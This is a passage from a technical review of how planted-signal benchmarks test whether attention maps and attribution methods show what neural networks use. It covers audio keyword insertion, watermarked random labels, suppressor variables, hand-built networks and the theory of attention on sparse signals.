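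The insertion may also leave *artefacts*, traces of the editing that reveal the label. Suppose the word and the noise both have a peak amplitude of 1. Where the peaks coincide, the sum reaches 2, so the experimenters have to halve the amplitude of the whole second. In the parts of that second without the word, the café noise then has half the amplitude it has in the rest of the clip, a drop of 6 decibels. The size of the drop depends on how the peaks line up, but most clips are likely to have one. Mahmood and colleagues say that their scaling prevents classification by amplitude. It prevents classification by peak amplitude, but it may create a dip in the background noise that reveals the label just as well.

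Each volunteer's recording also has its own room and microphone noise, which starts and stops abruptly at the edges of the inserted second. Audio networks can use such edges. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) introduced PartialSpoof, a dataset of genuine speech with synthetic segments inserted. *WeDefense* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a detector on this dataset and found that the joins between segments contributed most to its decisions. The joins were legitimate evidence there because the task was to detect tampering, but in a test of whether attention finds a word, they would let a network detect the insertion without recognizing the word.

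The position of the attention peaks could help distinguish these explanations. The word tends to sit in the middle of its one-second segment, so attention to the word should peak well away from the segment's edges, while attention to the joins should peak close to them. The distance from each peak to the nearest edge can be measured from the existing maps.

The café noise may also differ between the two classes. Mahmood and colleagues cite a single recording, which is one hour long according to its title. Their 3,030 clips need 101 minutes of noise, so if they used only that recording, some clips must share noise. This would be harmless if they drew the noise for both classes at random from the whole hour, but if each class's noise came from a different part, the network could learn to tell the classes apart by the background. They don't describe how they chose the noise.

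These flaws affect the ground truth differently. A network that detects a voice, or the dip in background noise, would still find its evidence inside the marked second. High precision could then correctly reflect where the evidence was, even though the network had not learned the word. A difference in the café noise would be worse, because it would spread the evidence for the label over the whole clip, making the marked second the wrong ground truth.

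DECENNT's connection tables provide some evidence that the network responds to the content of the word. Mahmood and colleagues made a second dataset with the word "nine". For "cat", the strongest connections were among medium and high frequencies, and for "nine" among low and medium ones, which they say matches the sounds of the two words. Connections averaged 0.89 for "cat" and 0.78 for "nine" inside the frequency range they highlighted for each word, compared with 0.69 and 0.63 outside it. But the network computes these tables from the sound, so different words could produce different tables even if the final decision depended only on the presence of a voice.

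In *Through the looking glass*, Mahmood and colleagues discuss this kind of shortcut themselves, with the example of a network that recognises photographs of aeroplanes by the blue sky. For the keyword test, the remedy is to insert something into the comparison clips as well:

| Comparison clips | Cues that could still reveal the "cat" clips |
|---|---|
| Café noise alone, as in the experiment | Editing artefacts, any voice, the sounds of "cat" |
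| Café noise plus a recording of an empty room | Any voice, the sounds of "cat" |
| Café noise plus one of many other words | The sounds of "cat" |

The editing has to be identical in both classes, including how much quieter the combined second is than the rest. Each stretch of café noise should also appear once with "cat" and once with the alternative, so that the background can't reveal the label. Warden's dataset contains 34 other words for the last row. In that version, attention should go to the inserted second in both classes, because the network can rule out "cat" only from the sound of the other word.

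One could also test the trained network, without any new training, on clips with "dog" or "bird" in place of "cat". If it still answered "cat", it would have learned to detect speech in general. If it answered "cat" even when the word was replaced with a recording of an empty room, it would have learned to detect the editing.

### A benchmark with several inserted sounds

*Steering Where to Listen* (Lin and Lee, 2026) presents a benchmark in which every candidate sound is an insertion, so an insertion can't reveal the target. Each of its 500 samples consists of three clips of about five seconds each, separated by a second of noise. A clip contains either an animal sound or speech in one of four languages, and no two clips in a sample have the same label. Lin and Lee gave all the clips the same average energy and matched the noise to it. They asked for each of the three sounds in turn, so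 the same recording has a different correct answer each time.

Lin and Lee tested two large audio-language models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, which take sound and text as input, without training either for this task. They ran a model with two instructions, one to find the part of the audio that contains, say, a cat and the other to analyse everything. The difference between the resulting hidden states gave them a *steering vector*. Adding a small multiple of this vector to the model's hidden states changes how much attention the text tokens pay to each moment of the audio. The predicted location is the window whose share of attention grows most compared with a run without the vector.

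The table shows the percentage of the correct clip that this window covered. For comparison, Lin and Lee also asked each model directly when the sound began.

| Method | First clip | Middle clip | Last clip | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random window | 20.8 | 41.6 | 20.8 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio, direct question | 36.9 | 53.0 | 5.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio, change in attention | 36.9 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 60.9 |
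| Audio Flamingo 3, direct question | 98.9 | 33.5 | 7.9 | 46.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, change in attention | 74.0 | 48.3 | 83.9 | 68.7 |

A random window covers twice as much of the middle clip as of the others, for the same reason that the middle of a "cat" clip is a good guess. Lin and Lee report each position separately, so readers can take this into account. Readers can also see that Audio Flamingo 3 tends to name the beginning when asked directly, whatever the sound.

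The change in attention does better than chance at every position. Loudness and editing can't explain this, because all three clips are insertions of equal energy. But the advantage is uneven, and for the middle clip Audio Flamingo 3 is less than seven points above a random window. In Lin and Lee's figures, Qwen2-Audio is strongest on the middle clip and weakest on the first, although their text says the middle is the weakest position for both models.

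This benchmark is stricter than the "cat" test about what the model has to recognise, but easier because the sounds don't overlap with one another or with the noise, and the method is given the length of the correct clip in advance. The method also measures the change in attention between two runs, using only the later half of the layers. An ordinary attention map from one run might not show the clip's location.

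## How can a test make sure the model used the planted signal?

A planted-signal test records where the experimenter put the signal, but the model may have used something else. In the keyword test, for example, the network may have detected the editing rather than the word. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains that a correct explanation depends on both the input and the model, while the known location it is scored against depends only on the input and its label. The test therefore compares two networks with the same expected map even if they reach the same answer in different ways.

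High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model used the planted signal. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with objects in the centre and at the edge, and designed the data so that both mattered for the label. The network classified every training image correctly but used only the objects at the edge. In an earlier test by Adebayo and colleagues, the background of each photograph revealed whether the animal was a dog or a bird, and the experimenters expected correct attribution maps to highlight only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. A map that highlighted the dog could therefore have been right.

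Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish ground truth about the data from ground truth about the model. Planting a signal establishes which features determine the label, but not which ones influence the model's prediction. An experimenter can find that out by making the signal necessary for predicting the label, measuring how the model responds when parts of the input are removed, or building the model by hand.

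### Random labels make the signal indispensable

Zhou and colleagues explain their remedy with X-ray images, some of which show cancer:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r and switch it otherwise.
2. Insert a pattern that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every image now labelled "cancer".
3. Train a network on these images and test it on others that went through the same steps.
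4. Accept the network only if its accuracy exceeds max(r, 1 − r).

A network that ignores the watermark can't be expected to exceed this limit, which is the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.8, even a perfect cancer detector agrees with the new label only 80% of the time. With r = 0.1, it could reach 90% by always giving the opposite answer. With r = 0.5, the new labels are random and can't be predicted from the X-ray itself. A network can memorise random labels for its training images, but that doesn't help it with new ones.

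On a finite test set, a network may exceed the limit by luck. With r = 0.5 and 1,000 test images, a network that ignores the watermark gets each image right with probability one half. The binomial distribution then gives the chance of a misleadingly good result:

| Accuracy on 1,000 images | Chance of reaching it without the watermark |
|---|---|
| 52% or more | about 11% |
| 55% or more | about 0.09% |
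| 60% or more | about 1 in 7 billion |
| 97% or more | less than 1 in 10^240 |

An accuracy of 52% is thus weak evidence that the network used the watermark, while 97% leaves no realistic doubt.

The guarantee is weaker if r is above 0.5. A network with 85% accuracy at r = 0.8 must have used the watermark for some images, but it could have classified most of them by the tissue. Zhou and colleagues also ran experiments with r between 0.5 and 1, and based their standard for a good map on the Shapley value, which divides the credit for accuracy between two groups of features by averaging what each adds alone and what it adds to the other. For a perfect classifier, the watermark should receive a share of at least 1.5 − r.

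That standard is doubtful. With r = 1, every image keeps its original label, so an accurate network could ignore the watermark, yet the formula still assigns the watermark at least half of the credit. This is because the formula calculates the accuracy "with the watermark alone" from how well the watermark matches the labels, whether or not the network uses it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this is counterintuitive. The problem disappears at r = 0.5, because a perfect classifier can rely only on the watermark.

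A network trained on random labels, however, no longer learns the original task. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the task by adding the planted signal to only part of the data. They enlarged sets of film reviews and online comments by 20% with copies that contained special tokens, such as "#0" or "#1". In these copies, the tokens alone determined the label. When every test text contained the tokens, networks trained on the enlarged data got at least 99.7% right on every test set, while networks trained on the original data got 50%.

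The logic is the same as at r = 0.5, because the original text in the altered test items doesn't help predict the label. The networks also stayed accurate on their ordinary task, losing at most 0.6 percentage points on average, which makes the design closer to real use, where a model learns a shortcut alongside legitimate evidence. Bastings and colleagues used this design to evaluate gradients and other attribution methods, but not attention weights.

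### The absence of a signal is also evidence

Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom edge. A network could check only the top edge and predict "negative" if it finds no watermark there. For a negative image, a faithful map would then highlight the empty top edge, and a test that counted only the bottom edge as correct would reject that map.

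Zhou and colleagues therefore score maps against the *joint effective region*, which covers every place that any of the insertions could change. This region is the same for both labels and includes every position where a randomly placed watermark might have appeared. Cutting an object out of an image can leave a similar clue. If an experimenter removes a dog and keeps the background, the shape of the hole still reveals what was there.

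A larger region is also easier to hit. In the keyword test the word could start almost anywhere, so the joint region would cover the whole clip, and every map would get a perfect score. The score therefore needs to be compared with the region's size. Zhou and colleagues measure the share of the total score that falls inside the region:

share = (sum of absolute scores inside the region) / (sum of all absolute scores)

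For softmax attention, the share of the map that falls in the planted signal's region is the sum of the attention weights there. If the network relies only on that region, a faithful map should have a share near 100%, while a map that doesn't depend on the input has a share about equal to the fraction of the input that the region covers.

They first applied this measure to image classifiers. They trained 100 networks on images of similar bird species, giving the images random labels and applying one of five alterations, such as blurring or a watermark, to those with one of the labels. They compared five attribution methods on the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% test accuracy. None of the methods reliably came close to a share of 100%. The best was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values and had an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image.

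The methods often did better when a watermark was present than when it was missing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detect the watermark and predict "negative" by default. If so, a reader who inspects only the heatmaps may misunderstand why the network classified an image as negative.

### Attention barely favours the words that determine the label

To test attention, Zhou and colleagues used a bidirectional recurrent network much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's and 12,000 beer reviews, including 1,000 for testing. They labeled each review positive or negative at random. They then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so only the articles predicted the label.

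The network got more than 97% of the test reviews right, so it must have used the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than equal weights would have given them. A single article is enough to determine the label, so a faithful attention map needn't highlight all of them. But it should still put its weight on at least one, so this redundancy doesn't easily explain the low total.

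Zhou and colleagues then added decoys. They split each review in half and made the articles in one half depend on the label. In the other half, they chose "a" or "the" at random and used it for every article. They trained 11 networks on each version of the data, and all exceeded 97% accuracy. The table compares the articles' share of the words with the mean and standard deviation of their share of attention.

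| Articles that reveal the label | Informative articles, share of words | Informative articles, share of attention | Decoys, share of words | Decoys, share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.9% | 10.3 ± 2.4% | none | none |
| First half only | 4.1% | 15.9 ± 25.7% | 3.8% | 5.9 ± 4.0% |
| Second half only | 3.8% | 12.0 ± 8.4% | 4.1% | 12.6 ± 9.3% |

With decoys present, the informative articles' share of attention was three to four times their share of the words. But when the informative articles were in the second half, the decoys received just as much attention, so a reader couldn't have told which articles mattered. When the informative articles were in the first half, the average hides large differences between training runs. One network put nearly all its attention on the informative articles, but this pattern did not hold when Zhou and colleagues repeated the training.

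In a recurrent network, a high attention weight on a word other than the planted signal may still be correct, because that word's hidden state can carry information about the signal. For example, the hidden state of "beer" in "the beer" can reveal that the article was "the", so a high weight on "beer" may correctly show which hidden state supplied the evidence. Even a decoy's hidden state can carry information from the other half of the review.

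The objection explains how the network could be so accurate with so little attention on the articles, but the heatmap is still misleading. Someone who sees "beer" highlighted will conclude that "beer" mattered, and in this experiment it didn't. Zhou and colleagues regard the debate as settled for their modified data. That is fair when attention is used to show which words mattered, but their experiment doesn't show whether attention correctly ranked the hidden states.

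A network that encodes each word on its own would help separate the two questions, because only the articles' own hidden states could then reveal the label. If articles still received little attention, mixing of information between words couldn't be the reason. The network might instead be multiplying small weights by large vectors.

Zhou and colleagues ran a related comparison with *rationale models*, which select some words from a text and pass only those to a classifier. When all articles were informative, nearly all of these models selected articles with almost perfect precision and recall. One failed model tended to pick the first few words of every review. With decoys, the models still chose articles almost exclusively, but some picked decoys and missed informative articles. These results fit the mixing explanation, since the classifier in a rationale model receives the selected words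 without their context. But training also pushed these models to select a set share of words, so mixing is not the only difference between them and the attention network.

### A model may need an input that doesn't predict the label

Even a signal that the model must use may not be the only thing it uses. Suppose one microphone records a signal plus noise, and another records only the noise:

x_1 = z + η

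x_2 = η

The signal z equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and η is the noise. If z = 1 and η = 3, the first microphone records z + η = 4 and the second records η = 3. Subtracting the second value from the first recovers the label exactly. The first recording alone is less reliable because 4 could also come from z = −1 and η = 5. The second recording alone is useless because the noise doesn't depend on the label.

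Statisticians call x_2 a *suppressor variable*. It has no statistical association with the label, but it improves the prediction by letting the model remove noise from another input. An attention layer can use x_2 this way by putting half of its attention on each position. With readouts of 2x_1 and −2x_2, the logit is then x_1 − x_2, which is always correct.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a more general case, in which the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations s_1 and s_2 and correlation c. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

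w_2 / w_1 = −c s_1 / s_2

If c = 0.8 and s_1 is three times s_2, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative input's, with the opposite sign. Gradients, SHAP, other popular methods, and tests that remove or shuffle inputs all give the suppressor some importance. A few methods give it none because they account for the correlations in the data.

Wilming and colleagues count any importance given to x_2 as an error. They define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, a definition they call tentative. This suits the evidence claim, because a neuroscientist looking for markers of a disease shouldn't mistake a channel of pure noise for one. But it gives the wrong answer for the use claim, because the model uses x_2, and a map without x_2 would show only half of the subtraction.

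Suppressors complicate any test that hides a signal in noise. Café noise just before and after a spoken word can help a network estimate the noise during the word, so attention outside the word isn't necessarily a mistake. The *XAI-TRIS* (2023) benchmark plants shapes on different backgrounds, one of which is correlated noise, to measure how suppressors affect the maps.

Features outside the joint effective region can help a network reach high accuracy, which weakens Zhou and colleagues' claim that they cannot contribute to it. For example, one of their alterations darkens the centre of a photograph. The surroundings are independent of the random label, but they can help a network decide whether the alteration darkened the centre or the whole photograph is dark. Exceeding the accuracy limit therefore proves that the network used the region, but not that it used nothing else. The test with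 articles in both halves of the review is safer, because "the" is easy to recognise whatever surrounds it. With decoys, the network also has to work out which half an article is in, and the other words may help it do so.

### Removing parts to measure what the model uses

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues don't assume that the model learned the intended rule. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images in which parts such as the beak, wings and tail determine the class. To find the importance of part j, they remove it and subtract the model's new output from the old one:

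g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

Removing part of an image usually produces an input unlike those the model was trained on, but the training images here include birds with missing parts. Removing a part therefore gives ground truth about what the trained model uses, so even an inaccurate model can serve as a test case. One time-series classifier used this way had an F1 score of only 0.63.

They turned each bird's outline into a time series of up to 1,251 points, which gives the distance from the centre to successive points on the outline. They then removed a wing from the picture and recomputed the series using the same centre. They argue that, because the centre is the same, each position in the two series refers to the same place on the bird. But removing a wing can also change the length of the outline, which would shift later points along the series even with the same centre.

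Removing one part at a time also has the weakness of leave-one-out scores. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a bird, the ground truth assigns zero to both, and a faithful map that highlighted them would score badly. The procedure only tests whether removing a single part changes the prediction.

### Networks built by hand

If a researcher sets a network's weights by hand, there is no doubt about how it reaches its answer. Zhang and colleagues built an image classifier that finds the most common of several target colours. It uses the standard ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers,

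G_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. A second step detects one exact value N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(G_(N−1)(x) − G_N(x))

A pixel's colour consists of a red, a green and a blue value. The network adds the three detectors for the target colour (R, G, B), subtracts 2 and applies ReLU again:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

The result is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels, and the count becomes the logit for that colour. Every pixel of the target colour therefore supports the answer equally, and pixels of the other target colours count against it. The example network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, which is comparable in size to a small conventional image classifier.

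With this network, Zhang and colleagues could check the sign of each score as well as its location. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the right pixels but gave some positive scores and others negative scores, even when they were close together and had similar colours. Zhang and colleagues also added channels that respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, and report that conventional removal tests then became unreliable.

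If a method fails on one ordinary-looking network with hand-set weights, it is not always faithful for networks of that type, but if it passes, it may still fail on another. Hand-set weights may also be unlike any that training would produce. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) discusses the compromise of training a transparent model, such as a linear one, and reading the ground truth from its terms. The ground truth then comes from the model itself, but researchers need a separate definition of it for each type of model, and most attribution methods were meant for opaque models.

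Hand-built networks are less useful for testing attention than for testing gradients or SHAP. Those methods can be applied to any finished network, but attention weights are part of the network, so whoever builds it chooses them. A hand-built example can prove that attention may mislead, but it can't show how often training produces misleading weights.

### A background that predicts nothing

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify shapes placed on busy pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The six classes were filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. The shapes' colour, size, rotation and position varied at random. Every class had the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test images used backgrounds absent from training. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so the researchers "reasonably assume"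 that the correct map is the shape.

The assumption is partly justified, because a background independent of the class plays the same role as random labels. A network given only the background would classify one image in six correctly, so 99% accuracy requires information from the shape.

We can be less sure that the network uses the whole shape, because a corner may be enough to rule out a circle. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports a similar problem with a planted house-shaped pattern made of a square and a triangle. Either piece alone led to the correct prediction almost as often as the full house. Empty shapes again raise the problem of a signal that consists of something missing. A network can tell an empty circle from a filled one only by looking inside the outline, where the empty circle has only background.

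Domeniconi and colleagues compare each map with the whole shape by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. If a network uses only a quarter of a shape's pixels, a faithful map that highlights exactly those pixels scores 0.5. A map that highlights the whole shape plus three times as much irrelevant background also scores 0.5.

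## When does training lead attention to the signal?

Standard training rewards a network only for predicting the correct labels, so attention will move to the signal only if that makes the labels easier to predict. Mathematical work on simple models gives conditions under which this happens. These conditions also help explain why some accurate networks attend to inputs other than the signal.

### Averaging dilutes a weak signal

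Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, study a task that resembles spotting a small lesion somewhere in a CT scan. Each input has L positions, and each position has a vector of d numbers. In a negative example, all the numbers are independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A positive example has the same noise, but R of its positions also contain a fixed pattern:

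x_k = θξ + noise, if position k contains the pattern

x_k = noise, otherwise

The pattern ξ is a unit vector and is the same in every positive example. Its strength is θ. The R positions vary between examples, and no position is strongly favoured.

Suppose a classifier takes a plain average of all the vectors and applies a linear rule to the result. Only R of the L positions contain the pattern, so the average contains it with strength θR/L. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1/√L along the same direction. Dividing one by the other gives

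signal-to-noise ratio = θR/√L

If half of the examples are positive, the best classifier of this kind has an error rate of Φ(−ratio/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When R is fixed and L grows, θ has to grow like √L to keep the error rate constant. A linear classifier with separate weights for every position needs the same growth, because the pattern's position changes from example to example.

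### Attention can detect a much weaker signal

The attention layer in this theory gives position k a score of β times the dot product of x_k and a trained *query* vector q, where β is a constant. If q points along ξ, positions that contain this pattern get higher scores. If q is also very long, the scores differ by large amounts and the softmax puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring position.

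The network can then classify an input by comparing the value at one position with a threshold. In a negative example, that value is the largest of L noise values, which is close to √(2 ln L) when L is large. In a positive example, a position with the pattern has a value around θ. If θ stays a fixed percentage above √(2 ln L), the error rate of the best attention classifier goes to zero as L grows. Barnfield and colleagues describe the required growth in θ as logarithmic, but their theorem requires θ to grow only as the square root of the logarithm of L.

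The last two columns of this table show the model applied to one signal position of strength 5, with half of the examples positive and the best threshold for each method.

| Positions L | √L | √(2 ln L) | Error with a plain average | Error with all weight on the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.03 | 40% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.29 | 49% | 15% |

Going from 100 to 10,000 positions multiplies √L by 10 but √(2 ln L) by only 1.4. These two columns show how the required strength grows with L, but they omit constants that depend on R and on the acceptable error rate, so they aren't the strengths at which each method starts to work. At 10,000 positions, √(2 ln L) is 4.29, yet attention still gets 15% of cases wrong with a signal of strength 5, because the theorem describes only the limit of very long inputs.

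The softmax is important for this result. Barnfield and colleagues also analysed a layer that converts each score separately into a weight between 0 and 1, so the weights need not sum to 1. Many noise positions then keep a sizeable weight, and the required signal strength again grows like √L. However, their proof assumes a fixed function with no adjustable cut-off. A function that gave zero weight to every score below about √(2 ln L) would also exclude most of the noise.

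Even the attention layer in the proof would have low sensitivity on some planted-signal tests, because it highlights only one position when several contain the signal.

### What two gradient steps do to the weights

The results so far assume the best possible query, but a network has to learn its query from examples. Barnfield and colleagues analyse a simple training procedure in which the number of examples grows in proportion to d and the number of positions stays fixed. All the parameters start at zero, so every position has the same attention weight at first.

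1. The first gradient step changes the bias and the output vector w, which converts the weighted sum into a logit. The query stays at zero, because attention can't affect the output while w is zero. The new w points partly along ξ, but it comes from plain averages, so its alignment with ξ shrinks like 1/√L.
2. The second step changes the query. In a positive example, the loss falls if attention moves to positions with a high readout, which are more likely to contain the pattern. This turns q towards ξ.
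3. The query is now fixed, and w and the bias are trained fully on new examples.

With enough examples, the query becomes almost parallel to the pattern after these two steps. Simulations with 1,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted alignment.

The query can also point in the opposite direction, so signal positions get less weight than noise. In a negative example, moving attention to positions with a low readout reduces the loss, so training turns q away from ξ. If positive examples are rare, this effect can outweigh theirs. Barnfield and colleagues show that a large first step on the bias prevents this for the usual classification loss. After such a step, the network predicts "negative" by default, so the negative examples are already classified correctly and hardly change the query.

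Attention doesn't always beat averaging in this model. Too little data or badly chosen step sizes can leave the query poorly aligned with the pattern. The trained attention classifier can then have a higher error rate than the linear classifiers, even with unlimited data for the final stage.

### A related result, and what the theory assumes

Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, study a network that predicts a number determined by one token in each sequence. The token's position is random, but a linear projection of the input reveals it. For example, one coordinate of each vector could mark the important token and another contain the value to predict. They show that a simplified attention layer approaches the best possible accuracy on this task and that training finds the hidden structure.

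Every sequence in the single-location task contains an informative token, whereas negative examples in Barnfield and colleagues' task contain none. The signal in the single-location task is also easier to detect. According to Barnfield and colleagues, it is comparable in size to the noise, while the signal in their own task is much smaller.

The most important assumption for interpreting attention maps is that positions are not mixed before attention, so a high weight on a vector containing the pattern is also a high weight on the pattern's position in the input. The theorems don't establish whether training would lead attention to that position in networks that do mix positions.

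Barnfield and colleagues' model also assumes that the noise is independent from position to position and that the pattern never changes. Neither assumption holds for a word spoken in a café, where the noise lasts for many frames and every speaker sounds different. The model also contains no other clues to the label, such as traces of editing.

### Accurate networks can focus on the wrong segment

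Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) also kept positions separate in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, but found that accurate networks often attended to the wrong one. In their task, one segment of the input determines the label and the others are background. A focus network computes the attention scores, and a classification network receives the average of the segments weighted by those scores. The training data include the label but not which segment determines it.

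They measured *correct focus*, the share of examples in which the informative segment gets the highest score. With nine segments, random scores would give 11%. They then built three cases in which trained networks reached 100% accuracy but had much lower correct focus. Each network had 200 training examples, and each segment was a point in a plane.

In the first case, there were three classes, and the focus network scored the informative segment above the background for only two of them. Since the classes were equally common, correct focus was about 67%. Such a network can still be accurate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose every background segment has a score of 0, and the informative segment has a score of 5 for classes 1 and 3 but −5 for class 2. For classes 1 and 3, the informative segment gets 95% of the weight, so the average lies close to it. For class 2, it gets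 less than 0.1%, and the eight background segments share the rest. The classification network only has to learn to predict class 2 when the average looks like background.

A linear focus network with 100% correct focus existed for this dataset, but training didn't find it. The network already predicted every label correctly, so better focus couldn't have improved its accuracy.

Pandey and colleagues treat this as a failure of interpretability, and the attention map would mislead a reader who took the highlighted background as evidence for class 2. But it may still reflect what the network used, because the absence of a signal is also evidence here. In the invented example, replacing the informative segment of a class 2 input with more background would leave the answer unchanged, so a faithful map should give that segment almost no weight. Correct focus therefore tests the evidence claim,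 not the use claim.

In the second case, correct focus was again about 67%, but the focus network was too simple to do better. If three classes sit at the corners of a triangle with the background at its centre, a linear score at the centre equals the average of the scores at the corners, so at least one class must score no higher than the background. The classification network can still compensate, as before.

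The third case had six classes and a more powerful classification network. This network could identify the class from a plain average of the segments, so it became accurate before the focus network had learned much. Correct focus ended at about 70%, although a simple linear focus network could have found the informative segment.

The signal-to-noise ratio explains when training is likely to lead attention to the signal. With nine positions (L = 9), one signal position (R = 1) and a signal strength θ of 30, the ratio θR/√L is 10. A plain average would then misclassify only about one example in 3.5 million, so attention could improve accuracy by almost nothing. The theory predicts a large advantage for attention when averaging fails, which is also when training on the labels strongly favors attending to the signal.

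Pandey and colleagues also built a more realistic version from small photographs. Each example was a mosaic of nine pictures, one of which showed a car, a plane or a bird and determined the label. The other eight showed other kinds of animals and vehicles. An ordinary softmax network reached 95% accuracy. Training also led its attention towards the informative picture, which had the highest weight in 80% of examples.

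They found some evidence of the same tendency in a network trained to write captions for photographs. When the network named an object, they used cosine similarity to compare its attention map with a box drawn around that object. The 20 patches with the most attention scored 0.43 on average, compared with 0.24 for 20 random patches. The complete map scored 0.54, but comparing this with the score for 20 random patches isn't fair because broader maps tend to overlap more with any box. For example, in an image of four patches with a box around one, equal weights score 0.5, while a single random patch averages 0.25.

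### Attention can fail to find a signal that averaging detects

Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, ran a planted-signal test close to the theoretical model. They created bags of 20 to 60 items, each a vector of 768 random numbers. In every positive bag, they chose 12 consecutive items and raised the mean of the first number by half a standard deviation. The networks received one label per bag.

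The table gives the *AUROC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. The cases are whole bags for classification and items within a positive bag for localisation, where the score is the attention weight.

| Method | Classification | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.752 | 0.500 |
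| Attention | 0.751 | 0.546 |
| Attention after smoothing across neighbours | 0.771 | 0.693 |
| Fixed bell curve over the middle items | none | 0.689 |
| Best possible | 0.810 | 0.884 |

Ordinary attention classified the bags no better than equal weights, and it barely located the planted block. The theory helps to explain both results: the 12 weak signals in a bag of 40 items are easier to detect together than one at a time. For a classifier that averages the items, θR/√L is 0.5 × 12/√40, or 0.95, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. But a shift of 0.5 is far below √(2 ln 40), or 2.7, so most of the highest values in a bag are noise.

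The limit of 0.884 is too high for ordinary attention because it applies to methods that can use an item's neighbours. A network that scores each item alone can reach at most 0.64, the probability that a shifted value exceeds an unshifted one. Attention therefore achieved about a third of the improvement over chance that this lower limit allows.

Smoothing blends each item's vector with those of its neighbours before attention. This breaks the assumption that positions aren't mixed, but it improves localisation here because neighbouring items usually belong to the same block. Local mixing can therefore make a map more accurate when the signal is continuous. However, the result was hardly better than a fixed bell curve that doesn't depend on the data, for the same reason that the middle of a clip was a good guess in the keyword test.

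### Do sparser weights help?

One possible remedy is to make attention choose fewer positions, so that the network can't rely on a broad average. Pandey and colleagues noticed that weights tended to be spread out when an accurate network had the wrong focus. They compared ordinary softmax attention with four alternatives:

- An *entropy penalty* adds a term to the training loss that is larger when the weights are more evenly spread.
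- *Sparsemax* replaces the softmax with the closest set of non-negative weights that sum to 1, which often sets some of them to exactly zero. For the scores of 1, 0 and 2 in "charming but dull", it gives all the weight to "dull", whereas the softmax gave that word 0.665.
- *Spherical softmax* divides each squared score by the sum of the squares. The same scores give weights of 0.2, 0 and 0.8. A score of −2 would get as much weight as a score of 2.
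- *Hard attention* passes only the segment with the highest weight to the classification network when making a prediction.

They tested all five on the photographs and on artificial points in a plane, again with nine segments and three classes.

| Attention | Photographs, accuracy | Photographs, correct focus | Points, accuracy | Points, correct focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 98.9% | 77.8% |
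| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 99.1% | 77.3% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 98.6% | 77.1% |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 96.2% | 71.8% |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 97.3% | 12.1% |

Sparsemax improved correct focus on the photographs by almost 12 points, with little change in accuracy, but it didn't help on the artificial points. The entropy penalty made the weights sparser on both datasets without improving focus on either. Sparsity alone isn't enough, because a network can put all its weight on the wrong segment.

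The results also depended on what attention averaged. In the networks above, it averaged the raw segments. When Pandey and colleagues averaged the last hidden layer of the focus network instead, correct focus with softmax rose to 86% on the photographs and 87% on the points. Sparsemax then had no advantage over softmax on the photographs. These figures are averages of a few training runs with no measure of spread, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to variation between runs.

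The largest reported gap between accuracy and correct focus is for hard attention on the artificial points, with 97% accuracy and a correct focus hardly better than chance. These two numbers can't both be right under the prediction rule that Pandey and colleagues describe. If the chosen segment is background, it contains no information about the label, so a network that sees only that segment can only guess among three classes. Accuracy can therefore exceed correct focus by at most 33 percentage points, which would limit accuracy here to about 45%. By the same reasoning, 100% accuracy would require a correct focus of at least 67%. Either the accuracy was measured with a different rule, for example one that still combined several segments, or one of the numbers is a mistake.

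### Telling the network where to look

Researchers can also add a penalty that favours attention maps with a certain shape or location. Harvey and colleagues developed *Normal Guidance* for scans in which the evidence usually occupies neighbouring slices. During training, their method calculates the mean and variance of the attended position, then penalises attention weights that differ from a bell curve with those values. The curve can move from scan to scan, and the method doesn't need labels showing which slices contain disease.

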